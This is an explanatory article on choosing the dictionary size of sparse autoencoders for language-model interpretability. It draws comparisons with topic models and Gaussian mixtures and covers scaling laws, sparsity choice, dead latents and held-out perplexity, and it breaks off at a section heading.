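# Choosing the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder, with lessons from topic models and mixture models

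## Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders and the number of topics in topic models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope each direction will match a concept a person can recognise, such as French text or the name of a city. The list is called the dictionary, and researchers must choose its size before training, without knowing what size is right. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a variant of the SAE, notes that because the number of concepts is unknown, people usually make the dictionary fairly large to capture as many of them as possible.

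A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents, and a mixture model finds clusters in a set of data points. Users of both must choose the number of themes or clusters in advance, just as users of an SAE must choose its dictionary size. They have spent decades trying ways to choose that number for topic and mixture models. How much of that experience applies to SAEs depends on how similar the models are.

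### Activations, features and the autoencoder

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, $x$. It has $d$ entries, where $d$ is 768 in some small models and several thousand in large ones. Single entries are hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the network represents features (properties of the input) as directions in the $d$-dimensional space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state it in roughly this form:

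$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ is the strength of that feature in the input. If only a few features are present at a time, the space can represent more features than it has dimensions, but their directions will overlap somewhat. Principal component analysis and related methods return at most $d$ directions, which is too few when there are more than $d$ features.

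An SAE estimates the directions from the activations alone, without labels. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Its output $z$ has $m$ entries, one for each latent (a learned unit of the SAE). The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $D$, by that latent's entry in $z$ and sums the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The number of columns, $m$, is the dictionary size, also called the width. The columns normally have length one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that otherwise one could shrink $z$ and lengthen the directions to match, so the scale of each would be arbitrary.

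In the original recipe, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the L1 norm $\|z\|_1$ multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the user sets. Since no latent has a negative activation, the L1 norm is the sum of the latents' activations. Many newer SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and control the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on every input, while a BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number of active latents per input over a batch. In all these designs, the sparsity, written L0, is the average number of latents active on one input.

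A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take activations with two entries and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 4) is then

$$2 \times (1, 0) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4)$$

so two latents are active, with activations 2 and 5, and the L1 norm is 7. But 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) gives (5, 4) as well, also with two latents, and an L1 norm of 9. Counting active latents cannot separate the two answers; the L1 penalty favours the first. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that several sparse codes can represent one activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed. Now add a fourth direction, (0.78, 0.62), which points almost straight at the activation. A single latent with activation 6.4 does the whole job, and the penalty falls again. The loss has improved, yet the larger dictionary has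 revealed no new property of the network. It has merely stored a combination.

Choosing the dictionary size $m$ takes more care than making it as large as the budget allows, because latents can split or duplicate one another, and concepts can be lost. In splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent of a smaller one. In duplication, several latents in the same dictionary represent the same concept. A concept is lost when no latent tracks it properly, either because the dictionary is too small and mixes it with correlated features or because a more specific latent activates in its place on some examples.

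The standard summary of fit is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Lower is better. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. If reconstructions miss by a squared distance of 2 on average, and activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, the FVU is 0.2. The sums should run over a held-out set, meaning activations that played no part in training.

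A poor FVU can come from the encoder even when the dictionary is large enough. SAEs descend from sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s. The older methods find $z$ by solving an optimisation problem for every data point, which does not scale to modern language models, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. An SAE's encoder instead estimates $z$ in a single pass, and the result may be worse than the best code the dictionary allows. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this shortfall, the amortisation gap. Two dictionaries with equally good directions can therefore differ in FVU because one encoder is more accurate.

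### Documents, topics and clusters

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) presented the best-known topic model, LDA, as a model for text corpora and other collections of discrete data. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. One topic might put most of its probability on "coach", "league" and "striker", and another on "council", "budget" and "vote". Each document is a mixture of $K$ topics. A news story about public money for a stadium might be 60% the first topic and 40% the second.

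LDA generates a document by first drawing its topic proportions, $\theta$, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For each word position, it then draws a topic according to $\theta$ and a word from that topic. Fitting the model means finding the topics and proportions most likely to have produced the observed words. The expected word frequencies in a document are a sum of the topics weighted by $\theta$, which is the same form as an SAE's decoder.

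A Gaussian mixture is simpler. To generate a data point, pick one of $K$ components, with probability $\pi_k$ for component $k$, and draw the point from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with that component's mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The density of the data is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

In a mixture model, each point comes from exactly one component, though the fitted model usually gives only the probability of each component. This resembles an SAE with L0 fixed at 1.

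| Part | SAE | LDA | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | An activation vector | The words of a document | A data point |
| Building block | A latent's direction | A topic (distribution over words) | A component (mean and covariance) |
| Number the user sets | $m$ | $K$ | $K$ |
| Make-up of one observation | Latent activations, mostly zero, with no fixed total | Topic proportions that sum to one | One component |
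| What keeps the make-up simple | L1 penalty or a fixed $k$ | The Dirichlet prior | The one-component rule |
| How to infer the make-up | One pass through the encoder | Approximate inference for each document | Bayes' rule, exactly |
| Usual measure of fit | Squared error or FVU | Held-out likelihood, often as perplexity (a per-word version of it) | Likelihood |

### From a topic model to the SAE objective

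*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) makes the resemblance in the table mathematical. It defines a model for vectors that is related to LDA, and derives the L1-penalised SAE objective from that model as a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A MAP estimate is the set of hidden values that is most probable given the data and a prior, which describes how plausible different values were before anyone saw the data.

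The continuous topic model generates an embedding, a vector that summarises a document. It keeps LDA's topic proportions $\theta$ but replaces words with small shifts in the embedding space. The model draws $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_k$, and the number of shifts from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$. For each shift, it picks a topic $k$ according to $\theta$, then draws a direction from a Gaussian centred on that topic's mean direction $\mu_k$ and a strength from a Gamma distribution (a distribution over positive numbers) with shape $\alpha_0$ and rate $\beta$. Each shift is its direction times its strength, and the embedding $x$ is the sum of the shifts plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

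The derivation makes three assumptions:

- **Many tiny contributions.** The mean number of pushes $\rho$ grows without limit while the shape $\alpha_0$ shrinks to zero, so that their product settles at a finite number $\kappa$.
- **Concentrated directions.** All pushes from topic $k$ point exactly along $\mu_k$.
- **Independent topics.** Given $\theta$, the total strength of one topic tells you nothing about the total strength of another.

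Topic $k$ receives about $\rho\theta_k$ pushes, and its total strength, $S_k$, is the sum of their strengths. The sum of independent Gamma variables with a common rate is also a Gamma variable, and its shape is the sum of their shapes, so $S_k$ approaches a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$ and rate $\beta$.

Next, add up over topics. By independence the overall strength $s$ has a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$ and rate $\beta$, and the topics' shares of it, $S_k/s$, follow a Dirichlet distribution centred on $\theta$. When $\kappa$ is large the shares hardly stray from $\theta$, so one can replace them by $\theta$ itself. With every push lined up along its topic's direction, the embedding becomes

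$$x = s\,(\theta_1\mu_1 + \dots + \theta_K\mu_K) + \text{noise}$$

If we write $z_k = s\theta_k$ and make the directions $\mu_k$ the columns of a matrix $D$, the equation becomes $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ has no negative entries. This is an SAE's decoder without the bias.

Bayes' rule then gives the quantity to minimise, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_{k}(1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k + \text{const}$$

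The first term comes from the Gaussian noise, the next two from the prior on $s$, and the sum from the prior on $\theta$. Set $\kappa = 1$ and every $\alpha_k = 1$, and both logarithmic terms vanish. Since the proportions sum to one, $s$ is just the sum of the entries of $z$, or $\|z\|_1$. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \beta\|z\|_1 + \text{const}$$

Multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE objective with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. On this reading, the penalty should be larger when the embeddings are noisier or the themes in them are weaker.

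One step in the argument is not rigorous, because replacing the shares by $\theta$ requires a large $\kappa$, but the final step sets $\kappa$ to 1, where the shares vary widely around $\theta$. The L1 penalty can, however, be justified without this argument. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives a MAP interpretation of SAE training from the older sparse coding approach, which puts a sparsity-favouring prior directly on $z$ without using topics. The topic model adds an interpretation of the latents. Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are best seen as themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that single latents may be better suited to exploring data than to controlling a model's behaviour.

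They also tested SAEs as topic models. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on five text datasets, merged the latents into 50 to 500 topics after training, and compared the results with eight neural topic models. The SAE topics had the highest average coherence at every number of topics, as judged by a language model. This is decent evidence that topics can be built from SAE latents. It is weaker evidence for the derivation, which doesn't cover the merging or the separate step that attached words to each latent.

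For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the paper gives a second, rougher argument. Without the limit of many tiny contributions, the prior on each latent has a spike at exactly zero (topic absent) and a spread of positive values (topic present). Finding the best combination of absent and present topics is computationally intractable, so the encoder picks a set of fixed size $k$. The user sets $k$ instead of the model inferring it. This argument also assumes that only a few topics contribute, which is roughly the opposite of the first assumption above.

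### Which assumptions suit language-model activations

The independence assumption is the most doubtful, because features nest and occur together. For example, text about football is usually also about sport. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that this assumption limits their derivation to SAEs with independent features, and they suggest hierarchical designs to overcome the limitation.

SAE training also assumes that activations are independent, which matters little for document embeddings and a great deal for tokens. The SAE loss is a sum over activations, with no term linking one to the next. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to a prior under which each token's latents are independent of its neighbours' and L0 has the same distribution at every position in the text. Their measurements on two language models contradict both parts. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to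 80% of the variance of an activation, and the activations' intrinsic dimension, a rough proxy for the number of concepts needed to describe them, rose steadily with position. Girrbach and Akata largely avoid this problem because they train on one vector per document. Anyone who trains on token activations should hold out whole documents, because a held-out token is hardly new data if its neighbours were in the training set.

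The mismatch can also cause problems in vision models. Mencattini and colleagues found that neighbouring image patches predict a patch's activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image, and that ordinary SAEs tend to split one visual concept across several latents. Adding a loss term that ties neighbouring patches together improved recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Some of the splitting that people attribute to a large $m$ may therefore come from the independence prior, in which case changing $m$ would not fix it.

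The assumption that features are concentrated directions is plausible for many features but wrong for some. Shi and colleagues review work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, each in a two-dimensional plane. No single direction captures a circle, so an SAE has to cover it with several latents, and a finer covering takes more of them. We don't yet know how common such features are, and the circles themselves are disputed because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can produce the same shape.

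The assumption of many tiny contributions is harder to judge. Girrbach and Akata illustrate it with simulated embeddings built from three topics. When each embedding has 5 contributions, the embeddings form clumps that squared error describes badly, and with 500 they form smooth clouds. It is not obvious which case better describes a single token's activation. The assumption may do little harm if it is wrong, because it mainly serves to turn discrete, word-like draws into a continuous strength.

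### Where the comparison weakens

The most obvious difference is scale. Topic modellers usually work with tens or hundreds of topics, while SAEs start at around a thousand latents. The SAE that Girrbach and Akata trained for general use on text has 49,152. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were live. A person can read a hundred topics in an afternoon, but every judgement about a dictionary of 16 million latents has to rest on a sample or an automated judge. The user chooses the dictionary size, so it is not a count of anything in the network. Shi and colleagues distinguish it from the unknown number of features, and they relay a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

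The second difference is that a topic model has fewer topics than vocabulary words, whereas an SAE has more latents than its input has dimensions. In Girrbach and Akata's tests, the vocabulary had 5,000 words and the largest number of topics was 500. Their large text SAE has 64 times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions. With more directions than dimensions, many different values of $z$ give the same reconstruction, as in the toy example above, and only the sparsity term distinguishes them. The latents can therefore change between training runs while the fit stays the same. Topic models also have unstable topics, but not for this reason.

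The third difference is the biggest obstacle to borrowing older methods. Much of the older work on choosing $K$ starts from the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data once the hidden variables are summed out. For a Gaussian mixture, this is a sum of $K$ terms. For LDA it has no simple formula, but Blei and colleagues supplied efficient approximations along with the model. An SAE has no ready equivalent. The encoder returns one value of $z$ rather than a distribution over possible values, and a sum over every possible set of active latents would have $2^m$ terms. Training also fixes only $\lambda$, which is not enough to determine both the noise variance and the strength of the prior.

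The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also cannot substitute for a likelihood. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from a mixture of two Gaussians in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two, at every penalty weight up to about 7. By contrast, no larger mixture model can have a higher expected likelihood on new data from this distribution than the true two-component mixture. Evaluating the SAE loss on held-out data would not solve this problem. The comparison already assumes unlimited data, so overfitting does not explain the larger dictionary's lower loss.

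A value of $K$ that suited a newspaper archive is therefore no guide to $m$, even as a starting point. The tests that topic modellers use to justify their choice of $K$ transfer better to sparse autoencoders. One can score a dictionary on held-out activations, retrain it from another random seed and see which latents recur, or ask a judge whether the inputs that activate a latent belong together. None of these tests requires a likelihood, whereas complexity penalties require one or a substitute for it.

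## Setting the purpose, the candidate sizes and the sparsity

Every test of dictionary size compares SAEs that are already trained, so researchers must first decide what the dictionary is for, which sizes to train, how many latents may be active at once and how long to train.

### What the dictionary is for

*Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013) argues that no method of automated text analysis is best for every purpose, so researchers should judge a model by how well it serves their question. Someone sorting parliamentary speeches by policy area might want 20 topics, while someone studying how one party talks about pensions might want 200, and neither is the true number of topics in the speeches.

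The argument applies to SAEs with one reservation. A topic only has to help a reader, but a latent is supposed to match something the network represents. A dictionary whose latents mix unrelated features is therefore bad for every purpose, and the purpose can only decide between dictionaries without this flaw.

If the aim is to survey concepts that nobody has listed in advance, a dictionary that is too small will have no latents for the rarer ones, and the user can't easily tell that they are missing. A dictionary that is too large adds spurious entries to the list. The discussion under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about SAEs on artificial data, reports that when an SAE had more latents than there were true features, some of the extra latents stood for combinations (a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle"), some were duplicates and some died. Someone surveying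 concepts could easily count the combinations as discoveries.

Someone looking for a known concept, such as insults or legal citations, wants one latent that activates on it and on little else. A small dictionary may have no such latent, while a large one may split the concept among several, so that a user who picks the best of them misses the cases the others cover. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested for known concepts in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using 61 labelled classification tasks and, for each task, the single latent that best predicted the label. On GPT-2 small, an early language model, larger dictionaries generally did better.

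Circuit tracing maps how latents at one layer influence later layers and the output. With a small dictionary, more of the computation runs through the reconstruction error, which has no labels. A large dictionary adds nodes to the map, may divide one step of the computation among many latents, and increases the compute needed for each map, especially for a big model.

For summarising a dataset, the evidence favours larger dictionaries. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the model Gemma 2 2B. In a test with correlations planted in a collection of texts, the larger dictionary recovered some of them, with a lot of noise. The smaller one recovered none, probably because it often lacked latents for the planted properties. Both could cluster news articles, so the size needed varied by task even within this one use.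 A dictionary that is too large makes the summary unreadable, but the user can fix that afterwards by merging latents, as Girrbach and Akata did. Merging doesn't help when the dictionary is too small, because it can't add latents the dictionary never learned.

Sometimes the dictionary size hardly matters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audited automatic labels for latents, mainly using a dictionary of 16,384 latents. It then repeated the central analysis at other sizes and sparsities, and the result held. For a general claim about a model or a method, a check like this is more useful than a long search for the best size.

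### Compute and training tokens

The compute per training token grows roughly in proportion to $m$, and larger dictionaries also need more tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grew as about $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary four times as large needs about 2.5 times the tokens and ten times the compute. The available compute therefore limits the largest candidate size, and the smaller sizes add little to the total.

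The number of tokens per latent still falls as the dictionary grows, by almost 40% for each fourfold increase. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, because each latent would have almost nothing to learn from. Published SAEs differ widely in tokens per latent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the training lengths for the original Gemma Scope as 4 billion tokens at 16,000 latents, 8 billion from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion at a million. That is about 240,000 tokens per latent for the smallest dictionary and 15,000 for the largest. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 had about 2,500, and none of these figures is a known threshold.

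The average also obscures how few examples rare concepts have. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens has 800 examples in 8 billion tokens, whatever the dictionary size. If 800 examples are too few to learn the concept from, extra latents won't help.

Some latents stop activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of latents die. They cut the share to 7%, even at 16 million latents, with two changes. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first responds to its own decoder direction, and they added a loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave.

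A comparison of sizes should report the number of live latents next to $m$. If 60% of the latents in a dictionary of 262,144 are dead, the user has trained the full dictionary but can use only about 105,000 latents.

### What the scaling law predicts

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations. With dictionary size $m$ and $k$ active latents, it is

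$$L(m,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_m \ln m + \gamma \ln k \ln m} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is essentially the FVU. The fitted constants are $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_m = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$. The second term is a floor that no dictionary size can remove. At a fixed $k$, the first term is a power law in $m$ with exponent $-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)$, or about $-0.16$ at $k = 32$ and $-0.22$ at $k = 128$. Putting in the constants gives these predictions:

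| Dictionary size | Predicted error, k = 32 | Predicted error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 65,536 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 262,144 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The error falls smoothly as the dictionary grows, with no bend that would indicate a natural size. At $k = 32$, each fourfold increase in size removes about a fifth of the error above the floor. Sparsity matters at least as much. At 16,384 latents, increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowers the error more than quadrupling the dictionary size does.

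The law can predict the dictionary size needed to reach a target error, and it can help identify a bad training run. If a large dictionary's error is well above the curve fitted to smaller ones, it probably had too few training tokens or too many dead latents. The constants need refitting for each language model, since larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted power laws at $k = 16$ to SAEs trained on embeddings of paper abstracts, and found exponents of $-0.12$ for astronomy and $-0.13$ for computer science. The GPT-4 formula gives $-0.13$ at the same $k$, but the agreement may be partly luck, because only the GPT-4 formula includes a floor on the error.

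The law does not determine which size to use. Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare errors across sizes, because a larger dictionary has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily. An infinitely large dictionary could use the shortcut from the earlier toy example to reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent.

### Sizes in current use

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It lists SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, with target L0s of 10 and 100. At four layers of each model, it adds SAEs with 64,000 latents and, for the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer updates and passes on), one million. The target L0s at those layers are 10, 50 and 150. The smallest and largest models get the same sizes, which suggests that the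 sizes were chosen more for convenience than from an estimate of how many features each model has. On the 1-billion-parameter model, larger dictionaries and higher L0s improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores. The suite includes extra random seeds for only one combination of size and L0, so researchers can't use it to measure how stability across seeds changes with size.

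*Qwen-Scope* (2026) instead sets the size by the expansion factor, which is $m$ divided by the length of the activation vector. A factor of 16 gives dictionaries of 32,000 to 80,000 latents, and one model also has a dictionary of 128,000 at a factor of 64. The L0 is 50 or 100. Older suites remain in use. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses SAEs of 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama 3.1 and 65,000 for Mistral.

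Teams training on other kinds of data often borrow these conventions. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) used sparse autoencoders with an expansion factor of 16 and $k = 32$ to compare networks that outline tumours in brain scans. It reports that smaller dictionaries gave broad latents that were harder to interpret, while larger ones encouraged splitting and more often gave latents with a single clear meaning. This supports raising the expansion factor to 16 but gives less reason not to go higher.

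For a language model, 16,000 to 262,000 latents is a sensible starting range, mainly because it allows comparison with published work. If there is a public suite of sparse autoencoders for the model, the user can try two sizes from it on the intended task before training anything.

### How many latents get used

Another way to check the upper end is to count how many latents activate at all as the dictionary grows. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) did this in *ELROND* for a method that explores what an image generator can produce. Their training examples were gradients, each describing how to change a prompt's embedding to move one generated image towards another. They fixed the prompt's concept ("monster") and $k = 32$, trained sparse autoencoders with six dictionary sizes on the same 50,000 gradients, and counted the latents that activated on at least one example.

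| Dictionary size | Active latents | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

Skierś and colleagues concluded that most of the added capacity went unused and adopted 2,048 as the most efficient size, which is reasonable if efficiency is the goal. But the number of active latents rose by 41% to 49% at every doubling, so the sweep shows diminishing returns but no upper limit.

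The small training set may explain much of the shortfall. At the largest size there were more latents than examples, and with 32 active latents per example, each latent would have activated on only 24 examples even if activations had been divided equally. Holding $k$ fixed also limited how many latents could activate. A larger training set, or a $k$ that rose with dictionary size, might have given a different curve. The count of 9,228 active latents also includes any that duplicate one another.

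The numbers therefore don't transfer to language-model activations, but the procedure does. If most of the latents added at some size stay inactive even with more data or better training, larger sizes are not worth training.

### Choosing the sparsity

The choice of L0 can distort a comparison of dictionary sizes. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features that tended to occur together or apart, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents on them. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly, and at 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

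The training loss rewards this mixing. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave a perfect dictionary only 5 active latents, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary that training had produced. A smaller example from their proof shows why. It has two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present, and only one latent may be active. The first feature appears alone 40% of the time, both appear together 40% of the time, and neither appears the remaining 20%.

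A latent that points exactly along the first feature makes no error when that feature is alone, and a squared error of 1 when both are present. Its average error is 0.4. Now tilt the latent so that it points along 0.6 of the first feature plus 0.4 of the second. The error is 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are present, so the average is

$$0.4 \times 0.31 + 0.4 \times 0.08 \approx 0.15$$

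The tilted latent has the lower loss, although it matches neither feature.

The best L0 depends on the dictionary size, so using the same L0 at every size does not make the comparison fair. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the cleanest dictionaries had an L0 near 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most frequent features that are active at once. An L0 that suits a small dictionary may therefore be too low for a large one.

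In a real language model nobody knows the true L0, so they look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions become more alike. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions $d_i$ and $d_j$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In the artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, at a range of L0s. In both models, the similarity jumped once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 labelled tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents did best near that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend choosing the elbow just before the jump instead of the minimum, because in one Gemma layer the curve had a long, flat bottom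 and its minimum was not very informative.

Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so many of them may be too sparse. The evidence comes from only a few layers of two small models, though, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. The choice also depends on the SAE's purpose, since Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved the prediction of known labels but made latents harder to explain with simple patterns of tokens. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent.

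When the right L0 is uncertain, it is better to start too high than too low. In the artificial data, SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 recovered the features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong latents.

### Reading neurons instead

A dictionary may not be necessary. A network already has neurons, the units inside its feed-forward layers, and its architecture fixes their number. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but recent work questions how common that is. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if one treats positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron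 rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is weaker, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Reading neurons directly avoids choosing $m$, training a dictionary and dealing with differences between training runs. But it doesn't decompose the residual stream, and one concept may still involve many neurons. For tracing circuits through the feed-forward layers, neurons are worth trying first, and a dictionary is worth using only if it does better.

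### A design for the comparison

Good starting sizes for a language model whose activations have a few thousand entries are 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents. A factor of four between sizes suits a first round because the error changes slowly with size. A second round can use a factor of two around the most promising size. A dictionary of a million latents is worth trying only if the purpose requires rare concepts and the corpus contains enough examples of them.

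Every dictionary should train on the same documents in the same order, with whole documents held out for testing. All sizes should get the same number of tokens, enough for the largest to converge. A workable rule is to stop when the last fifth of training has lowered the largest dictionary's held-out error by less than 1%. The learning rate should differ between sizes. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate that still converged fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so each fourfold increase in size halves it.

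The sparsity can be set in a pilot that trains one SAE of each size at each of several L0s, such as 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25. For each size, the L0 to use is the one just above the jump in decoder similarity. If labelled tasks are available, they can be used to check the choice. The main comparison can then be run twice, once with each size at its own L0 and once with all sizes at a common L0. If the ranking of sizes changes between the two, sparsity is driving at least part of the result.

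Each size and sparsity setting should have at least three random seeds. With three sizes, this comes to 15 pilot runs and 18 main runs. At equal training length, the two smaller sizes together add only about 30% to the compute needed for the largest. If there isn't enough compute, it is better to lower the largest size before cutting the number of seeds, because one run per size can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed. The rules for sparsity and stopping should be written down before looking at any results.

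## Held-out fit and what it misses

The test of the candidate SAEs that takes the least compute is measuring their fit to the held-out documents. The equivalent test has long helped topic modellers choose $K$, because a topic model with too many topics can fit new documents worse. It is less useful for choosing the size of an SAE, because having too many latents rarely worsens the fit.

### Perplexity and document completion

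The usual measure of fit for topic models is perplexity. For $M$ held-out documents, where document $d$ has words $w_d$ and length $N_d$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{M} \log p(w_d)}{\sum_{d=1}^{M} N_d}\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each held-out word a probability of 1/500 has a perplexity of 500, and one that guesses uniformly at random has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size.

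To compare values of $K$, one trains a model at each value on most of the documents and computes perplexity on the rest. Blei and colleagues held out 10% of two collections, scientific abstracts and newswire stories, and compared LDA with older models. One of these, the mixture of unigrams, assigns a single topic to each document. Its perplexity on the newswire stories was 22,266 with 2 topics and more than $10^{264}$ with 200. With more topics, each topic is fitted to fewer documents and gives almost no probability to words missing from them, so one unexpected word in a new document can raise perplexity enormously. Reserving some probability for every word in every topic prevents this, but LDA still had lower perplexity than the corrected model.

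The probability of a document, $p(w_d)$, is hard to compute because it is a sum over every way of assigning topics to the words. With 50 topics, a 200-word document has about $10^{340}$ possible assignments, so researchers have to estimate the sum.

Document completion asks for a prediction instead. One splits each held-out document into a first part, $w^{(1)}$, and a second part, $w^{(2)}$, and scores the model on

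$$P(w^{(2)} \mid w^{(1)}) = \frac{P(w^{(1)}, w^{(2)})}{P(w^{(1)})}$$

The common shortcut estimates a document's topic proportions from its first half and keeps them fixed when scoring the second. In *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models*, Wallach, Murray and colleagues (2009) found this shortcut fairly inaccurate, even with extra computing time. It also understated how much worse the model became when they mixed random noise into the topics.

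### The harmonic mean estimator

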